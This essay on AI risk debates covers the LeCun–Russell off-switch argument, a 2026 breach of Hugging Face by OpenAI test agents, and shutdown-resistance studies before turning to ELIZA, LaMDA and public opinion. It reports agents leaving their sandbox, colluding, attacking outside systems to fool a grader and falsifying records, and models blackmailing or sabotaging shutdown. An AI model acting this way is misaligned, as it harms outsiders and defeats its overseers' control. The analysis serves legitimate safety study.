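Stuart Russell pressed this point when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

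Suppose a delivered cup is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, on average it delivers 0.99 cups. If it presses the button, it delivers 1. Because nothing else counts in the robot's objective, that difference is enough to make pressing the button the better choice, even for a robot without fear, hatred or ambition. The result would be the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

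Zador asked why attacking people would be the best solution when people retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 5 percent chance that other people will stop the robot before it delivers, pressing is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. The robot gains from an attack only when the attack is less risky than the off switch. Zador's objection is therefore strong for less capable machines, but it weakens as machines get better at avoiding the consequences of their actions.

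Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too. The force field would hurt nobody, but it would stop people from turning the robot off, which is what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

LeCun first replied that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. That is correct for a single errand, but many useful jobs don't end. Suppose the robot gets 1 unit of reward for every day of work it completes over 1,000 days, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that someone switches it off for good before it finishes that day's work. It can expect about 99 units. If it first makes sure that nobody can reach the switch, it can expect 1,000. Interfering therefore gains it about 900 days' worth of reward, compared with a hundredth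 of a cup of coffee on the single errand.

### Why not include brakes?

LeCun's main reply was that nobody competent would build such a robot. He wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding terms later. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but carmakers include brakes.

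A safeguard term solves the example as Russell stated it. If the term subtracts 1,000 cups for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −999 and the robot won't do it. But the term covers only what the designers thought of. Locking the kitchen door keeps the person away from the switch without harming anyone, so it is still worth 1 against 0.99. If the designers add a penalty for locking doors, the best remaining option will be something else they forgot. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to write down one at a time, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

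When asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values, Russell answered that we do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app to select content. Russell said this supported his point, since Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and it had given that objective to a system that reached billions of people.

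Facebook's experience supports both of them. Its engineers were not stupid, yet they gave a powerful system a bad objective, so LeCun was too confident that only fools would do this. But they noticed and changed it, as LeCun said people normally do when a technology has bad side effects. We can't infer from this example what would happen with a system that could prevent the change and had a reason to. LeCun himself said the remaining disagreement was whether people might accidentally build systems powerful enough to threaten everyone, with bad objectives that are impossible to modify.

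Russell proposes leaving machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. This can give the coffee robot a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100, fetching coffee is worth 1, but in the remaining case a toddler is in the robot's path and the trip is worth −100. The person reaches for the switch only in that case. The expected value is 0.99 if the robot leaves the person alone and −0.01 if it disables the person. The robot still has a 1 percent chance of being switched off, but that now leads to a better outcome by the robot's own measure, because the person has information the robot lacks. This works only while the robot remains uncertain and expects the person to know better.

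Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a kind of referee, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with humanity at stake. Bengio thought people would probably, but not certainly, find a solution.

Another of LeCun's arguments has aged badly. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, he argued, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to that objective, so they could not deviate spontaneously. Until someone had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the participants in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". His description fit most AI in 2019, but by 2026 companies were running agents that worked toward a goal for days at a time.

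### The breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents carried out the whole intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not know whose AI was responsible.

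Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research. The two accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, though nobody had planned this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 percent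 of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during it were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

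The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of the benchmark and expected a grader to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

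OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI then restarted the tests. Its own alarm did not lead to an investigation until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these failures. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had also not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters revealed it.

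The intrusion is well established because Hugging Face recorded it before anyone knew its source. The reasoning of individual agents is less certain. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from the report, and the transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, a model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

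### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

LeCun was unimpressed by the breach. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agents run, which he called leaky and horribly designed.

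The claim about what the agents had been asked to do is false if taken literally. METR found that the instructions clearly allowed only one way of attacking the target software, and that the agents were told any other approach would fail the task. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized. One of them held back until another agent, which had no authority over it, posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part, which suggests the attack was not simply the assignment, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

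LeCun may mean that the agents pursued the goal their training had rewarded, which was to pass the test. Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. But Russell made a very similar point in 2019 about a robot that is dangerous because it pursues the objective it was given. If LeCun's explanation is right, the breach is an example of a machine harming outsiders without any wish to dominate them.

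It also exposes a gap in the argument from evolution. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not go through natural selection, but they did go through training, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Nobody at OpenAI had to build in a drive to gain access to other computers, because access seemed useful for passing a test.

The evidence that the breach was preventable is much stronger. OpenAI later found that, on the same benchmark, the model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also concluded that its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face if it had been running. LeCun had these kinds of safeguards in mind. If the hundredfold reduction had carried over to the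 July attack, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700, each with far fewer partners to work with.

But OpenAI already had versions of these brakes and did not use them in the tests. It left some off on purpose to find out what the models could do without them. In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be so stupid as not to include brakes. One answer is that a sensible person sometimes has a reason to take them off. Any company that wants to measure the worst its system can do will have the same reason, and the test becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

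### A familiar engineering failure

Security specialists tend to share LeCun's view that better engineering is the answer, though some are less calm about the risks than he is. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. Dinaburg admits that aligning AI looks much harder than his own work, which is partly why he would start with security. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, sees a less familiar threat, because existing defenses were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. She thinks 10,000 coordinated AI agents will eventually find a way in.

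Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, goes further and argues that concerned researchers are part of the danger. If people define superintelligence as an AI that can get past any security measure, security is useless against it by definition, and they will rely entirely on alignment. Korman thinks this attitude leads companies to neglect ordinary protections. The breach gives this criticism some support, since ordinary protections would have helped a great deal. But that doesn't make alignment the wrong thing to work on, because flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out but not why they tried to.

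In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It first described them mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models. According to Hall, Anthropic concluded that the faulty setups created the opportunity, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness led them to take it.

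The Australian Medicare incident might seem the better test, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. On June 18 an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs accessed files on a government statistics portal. The government says it accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI informed the government 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a hack.

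The facts are more modest and partly in dispute. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal existed to give anonymous users health statistics. OpenAI says its model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese says the model also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this as of late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records. If Albanese is right, an agent overstepped its limits on an ordinary research task, so tests that invite hacking can't fully explain such behavior. If OpenAI's narrower account is complete, the incident adds little evidence.

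Concerned researchers see these incidents as examples of harm without malice. Coxon told *Wired* that events such as the Hugging Face breach helped persuade him to speak out. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they worked hard to fool what they took to be an automatic grader. The agents tested ways of falsifying their own records, and METR found small, easily noticed falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

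The breach is much weaker evidence for the defeat premise, that machines could overcome human resistance. Hugging Face detected the agents and removed them, and OpenAI deactivated the main model. The agents got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause and spent days on a check that did not exist. LeCun's prediction that defenders would have AI too came partly true. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and AI helped the company analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. However, the agents had already spread through several of its systems over a weekend. The first commercial models that Hugging Face tried also refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use an open model.

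### Machines that avoid shutdown

Russell's robot interferes with its off switch, which is a more specific danger than cheating on a test. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested for this behavior in 16 models from several developers, with each model managing email at a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost disappeared.

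Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tried a simpler setup the same year. OpenAI's o3 model was working through a series of math problems when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it could finish. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

The obvious objection is that the researchers contrived these situations. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenario left the model few alternatives and placed the compromising information in front of it. A model trained on human stories might simply be continuing a familiar plot. But Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. If it had been continuing an obvious fiction, one would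 expect the opposite. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a more damaging objection to Palisade's result. They argued that o3 had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some newer models interfered even when explicitly told not to, up to 97 percent of the time. Clear instructions therefore help a lot, but they don't work reliably for every model. None of these experiments measured how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

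The July 2026 breach provides unstaged evidence of unexpected behavior. Some agents gave up their own runs by volunteering for experiments that were likely to end their work or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the group. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were already close to zero and that the sacrifice was "rational". Another dropped a risky experiment after estimating a more than 10 percent chance that it would ruin the agent's task. The agent also estimated that the experiment could help only if an existing method failed, which it put at less than 5 percent.

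An animal with a survival instinct does not usually reason like this, so Zador and LeCun seem to be right that these systems lack one. But the coffee robot lacks one too. It protects itself only because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, and it would destroy itself if that got the coffee delivered. The agents' behavior fits this pattern fairly well, except that many of them were also serving goals they had picked up from other agents. Such a machine might accept a shutdown in one situation and resist it in another, depending on its goal. That makes it less frightening than a machine that always resists shutdown, but harder to predict.

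### The Argument from Human Frailty

If machines have no will of their own, the real danger may seem to lie in people, a view Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. Zador and LeCun end their article with a version of it, saying that they expect people to stay in charge of even the most dangerous robots, so any disaster would be our own fault. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view when he called the Hugging Face breach the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

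AI could be an existential risk even if the argument is right that it causes serious harm only when people design it, release it or use it badly. That premise is hard to deny, since every AI system has makers who could have acted differently. But who deserves the blame for a disaster is a separate question from how likely the disaster is. People would also be to blame for a nuclear war, and that doesn't make nuclear weapons safe.

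Better technology can make the same human weakness more dangerous, as Bengio argued in the 2019 exchange. When the only agents were individual humans, he wrote, the harm from a mistake or a bad rule was limited and local. More powerful tools and organizations increase the harm and leave less time to react. An engineer who misread a warning sign in 1996 might have lost a day's work, while a similar oversight at OpenAI in 2026 contributed to a break-in at another company.

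The Argument from Human Frailty also fits badly with LeCun's other defense, his 2019 claim that designers would not be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. If things go wrong because people are careless or malicious, people will sometimes leave out the safeguards. A skeptic can say that people make mistakes but correct them in time, which is close to what LeCun believes. But that depends on how fast people can react compared with the systems they build, and showing that humans are at fault doesn't show that they can react fast enough.

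The argument is more useful as practical advice. Many of the failures before the July breach were organizational, and OpenAI's response includes clearer rules about who must report a problem and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The argument is also a good reminder of the risk of deliberate misuse. Bengio worried that a single person acting out of greed or stupidity could release a dangerous AI, and noted that this would not require superintelligence.

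Zador and LeCun's confidence that the robots will remain under our command has less support. OpenAI's managers were responsible for the agents in July, but for several days they were not in command because they didn't know what the agents were doing.

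## ELIZA and LaMDA: why people see a mind in fluent text

A machine can cause harm without a will of its own, but people readily attribute a will to a machine that talks. They already did so in the 1960s with ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ELIZA's rules are simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it clear how little the program understood.

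### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that searches the user's text for keywords from a list called a script. Each keyword has a rank, and the program acts on the highest-ranked one it finds. One rule cuts the sentence into parts, and another reassembles some of them around a stock phrase. The program also swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your".

Suppose a woman types "I am angry with myself." The program changes this to "you are angry with yourself", which fits the pattern "you are" followed by anything. It copies the rest into a ready-made question and prints "Is it because you are angry with yourself that you came to me?" Next she types "My sister never calls me." The program finds the keyword "my", and its script lists "sister" as a family word, so it prints "Tell me more about your family." If she repeats the complaint, the program moves to the next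 phrase on its list and prints "Who else in your family never calls you?" When she says that it rained all day, the program finds no keyword, so it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to a sentence it stored earlier, with "Earlier you said your sister never calls you."

The program would have given the same kind of attentive-looking reply to nonsense. If she had typed "I am a Tuesday", it would have asked whether she came because she was a Tuesday.

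The script in this example, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who found the original code in MIT's archives, stress that ELIZA was a general system and DOCTOR only one of its scripts, which also included a mathematics tutor. Weizenbaum had a good reason to choose a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. People who make the same assumption about DOCTOR credit the program with intelligence it lacks.

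Some of the insight in ELIZA's replies also came from Weizenbaum, who wrote the script. He gave the keyword "everybody" a high rank because he thought people who complain about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. So when a user typed "Everybody hates me", the program could reply "Can you think of anyone in particular?"

Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) collects his later accounts of a more famous case, that of his secretary. She had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that very short contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The ELIZA effect is now the name for the tendency to credit a program with understanding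 because it uses language as people do.

Weizenbaum's evidence for the effect was thin. He did not say how many users were hard to convince, and his secretary's request doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The effect extended to psychiatrists, many of whom, Weizenbaum recalled, became "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for their work.

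### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that a chatbot was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. The chatbot ran on LaMDA, a large language model that Google was testing internally. Lemoine had studied computer science and worked at Google for seven years, so like Weizenbaum's secretary, he was not naive about software.

*The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes how Lemoine reached this view. His job was to check whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. When he talked to it about religion, it began to mention its rights and personhood. In another conversation, they discussed whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine pointed out that butlers get paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. This apparent awareness of its own needs impressed him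 most. LaMDA also told him that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), he said it had told him it had a soul.

His judgment rested almost entirely on these conversations. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku. He said he reached the conclusion as a priest and only then tried to prove it with experiments. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) quotes his defense that "no accepted scientific definition of 'sentience' exists", which leaves people to rely on personal or religious beliefs. He was right that the science is unsettled, but that doesn't make conversation a good test of sentience.

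Tiku's conversation with LaMDA shows why its statements about itself are bad evidence of a mind. When Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had given the answer she seemed to want. That is plausible, but it applies equally to Lemoine. Last Week in AI's *LaMDA's Sentience is Nonsense* points out that he had prompted LaMDA with his own assumptions about what it wanted people at Google to know. If LaMDA gives people the answers they seem to expect, neither conversation is evidence about its inner life. The transcript Lemoine published is also less spontaneous than it looks. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, says that he combined several sessions and edited some of his own prompts, though never LaMDA's responses.

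LaMDA's words about death also differ from the behavior seen in the shutdown experiments of 2025, in which models took steps that could keep them running, whether or not they felt anything. LaMDA produced a sentence about fear, and human writing contains a great many of those. Nothing in Lemoine's account suggests that LaMDA tried to keep itself running.

Google reviewed and rejected the claim, put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and fired him the following month, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot*. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that nearly all AI researchers thought he was wrong. Last Week in AI argued that LaMDA could not be conscious because it did nothing between messages, much like a keyboard that nobody is touching. That argument is harder to apply to an agent that works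 for days on its own.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google executives who dismissed the claim, had just written in the *Economist* that he increasingly felt he "was talking to something intelligent". He later argued, in the *Noema* article he co-wrote, that AI's existential risk is an illusion. So someone can find a chatbot strikingly mindlike without thinking it is sentient or that its successors will kill us.

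### Why fluency suggests thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, attribute the effect to habits people formed by talking to one another. When we hear a sentence, we assume that a thinking person produced it, and we use what people say to work out what they know and want. Until recently this almost never failed, because practically all coherent text came from somebody who knew something about the world and had a reason for writing. The same habits now lead people into what Mahowald and colleagues call the fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thought.

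*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people attribute beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none, especially when the system uses language and responds to what they say. This fits the secretary's behavior, if she did feel that ELIZA understood her.

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ability that usually come together in people. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It lets a speaker say "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" and not "is on the table", even though "cabinet" is singular and much closer to the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A system that writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" uses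 correct grammar but fails to keep track of the fact that there is no dog.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people with severe aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose nearly all their language but can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can go on speaking while they lose basic knowledge, such as the usual color of a pumpkin. In brain scans, the regions that respond to sentences do not respond to mathematics or logic. Even in humans, then, language or thought can be impaired without the other, though we rarely meet anyone this has happened to.

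*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes such a sharp division between language and thought. It argues that two abilities can use different parts of an adult brain without having developed separately, and that language may shape thought in ways that studies of aphasia do not test. This is a fair objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters less for judging a chatbot, which only requires remembering that good grammar doesn't show an ability to reason.

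Lemoine called LaMDA the best research assistant he had ever had and said it had good ideas about some of the hardest problems in science. When Tiku asked it for bold ideas on climate change during the visit, it replied in fluent sentences, but its suggestions of public transportation, less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags were not bold.

### Mistaking a machine for a person

Experiments have studied two mistakes. People may take a machine for a human, as some of ELIZA's users did, or they may know it is a machine but still believe it has a mind, as Lemoine did.

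Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied the first mistake with 4,600 participants. The participants read personal profiles like those on dating, job and holiday-rental sites, some written by real people and others by language models of the time. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly only 50 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Neither money for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

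The participants tended to make the same mistakes, so they were not simply guessing. They took first-person pronouns and stories about family as signs of a human writer, although neither distinguished human profiles from AI ones. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, although the human profiles contained more errors. Nonsense and repetition were real signs of AI, and a simple rule using only those two cues would have been right 58.8 percent of the time. The researchers then used the false cues to select AI profiles that would seem especially human. Readers judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the human-written profiles. A machine can therefore seem more human without becoming more intelligent, for example by mentioning family.

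*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment using the test named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine has as good a claim to intelligence as a person if judges cannot tell the two apart. In each game, a judge exchanged messages for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the human. The participants, 126 students and 158 online workers, produced 1,023 usable games. Some of the models had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and writes very short messages with slang and no periods. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

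| System | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against. The persona roughly doubled its score without giving it any new ability to reason. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-4o, a model that could write computer programs. By 2025 people had learned what chatbots sounded like, and some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

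The judges' reasons mostly concerned style and the flow of conversation. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. So Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than an actual person to win. That is true, but a machine can still win through its style if that is what judges look at.

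### Crediting a machine with feelings

Lemoine's mistake, if it was one, has to be studied differently, with participants who know what they are judging. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences. About two thirds allowed at least some possibility that it could. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* overstated this result by reporting that most people say yes, since the two thirds include anyone who thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious but wouldn't rule it out.

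*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who were more familiar with chatbots attributed more consciousness to them. This does not necessarily contradict Weizenbaum's expectation that explaining a program would destroy its magic, because people can use a chatbot often without learning how it works. People who sense a mind in a chatbot may also use it more for that reason.

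*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's expressions of emotion and reflections on itself did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made some readers more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Phrases such as "I might be wrong" can also strengthen the impression. Cues like these persuaded Lemoine, who was moved by LaMDA's remarks about its fears and needs.

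Crediting a system with feelings is also different from thinking it is clever, so the ELIZA effect can make people feel sorry for a chatbot without making them trust it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had people rate a model's mental capacities, then let them revise their decisions after reading its advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions and consciousness, were if anything less likely to follow it.

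### Dismissing ability as talk

People who know about the ELIZA effect can make the opposite mistake and underrate a program because they know how it works. Weizenbaum opened his ELIZA paper by remarking that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. ELIZA deserved this, but almost any machine can be described as a collection of simple steps, including a calculator, which still gets the right answer. Similarly, saying that a language model only predicts the next word describes how it produces text but doesn't show what it can do.

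Mahowald and colleagues thought a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, because people put so much of what they know into words. They did not claim that language models could never reason. The failures they listed came from models that developers replaced years ago, so citing them as the limits of AI is out of date. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones.

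Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial sign of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, which is a better test than conversation. ELIZA could not do this, since it discarded nearly everything the user typed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 plainly could. They built on what they read and on one another's results, which good grammar alone could not have achieved, and anyone who had dismissed them as similar to ELIZA would have badly underestimated them.

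It can even be useful to talk about a chatbot's beliefs and goals. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents the argument that we can often predict what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful assistant that believes certain things and wants to be honest. If the predictions keep coming true, perhaps something inside the model corresponds to those beliefs. But the model might instead be playing a role, as an actor plays Hamlet, and we can predict what Hamlet will say without thinking he exists. The difference may not matter much to someone who only needs to know what the system will do next.

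Confident denials of AI consciousness may also have gone too far. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness in near-term AI may be impossible, but not obviously so, because experts do not know what consciousness requires. He notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. The theory, probably the leading scientific account of consciousness, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once.

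In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure resembling such a workspace in the middle layers of a large language model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), commenting on the finding, see several close similarities to the human workspace and think the machine approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing. They also stress key differences, including in anatomy and sense of self. The finding does not show that the model feels anything, and it will not persuade people who reject the theory. But it is better evidence than LaMDA's statements to Lemoine, because it comes from examining the inside of the model.

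## ChatGPT: how fluent language changed judgments of the threat

Most people judge AI by talking to it, and until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, most had never talked to a good chatbot. If people tend to see a mind behind fluent text, as the ELIZA effect suggests, ChatGPT should have changed how dangerous they think AI is, though it is less obvious in which direction. A machine that talks well seems more capable and so perhaps more threatening, but it can also seem patient and polite, which makes it hard to imagine as an enemy.

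### Public concern before and after

The clearest jump is in surveys by the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results since 2021. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, through the latest survey in June 2026. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but the December 2022 survey used the same wording as the later ones. It took place about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most people had not tried it, so it is close to a measure of opinion before ChatGPT.

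The timing fits the idea that fluency frightened people, but the news could also have worried someone who had never opened a chatbot. Those eight months included the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's resignation from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. There is also no comparable group of Americans unaffected by ChatGPT's release to compare against.

The later trend in public concern is harder to explain by fluency. Models wrote better every year, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, though the wording of that question changed. Overall concern did not change, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows large changes by age. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

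| Age | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, although both groups have access to the same chatbots. Fear for jobs may explain part of the rise among the young, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. It doesn't explain the fall among the older group, who also became more pessimistic about jobs.

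Pew asked about daily life, and someone can worry about a job without worrying about extinction. Monmouth University (2023) asked about extinction directly and found that in January 2023, 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44 percent in 2015. Views on jobs and quality of life had barely changed. Stein-Perlman (2023) notes in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that 60 percent had by then heard of products such as ChatGPT. But the polls were eight years apart, so the worry could have grown at any point between them.

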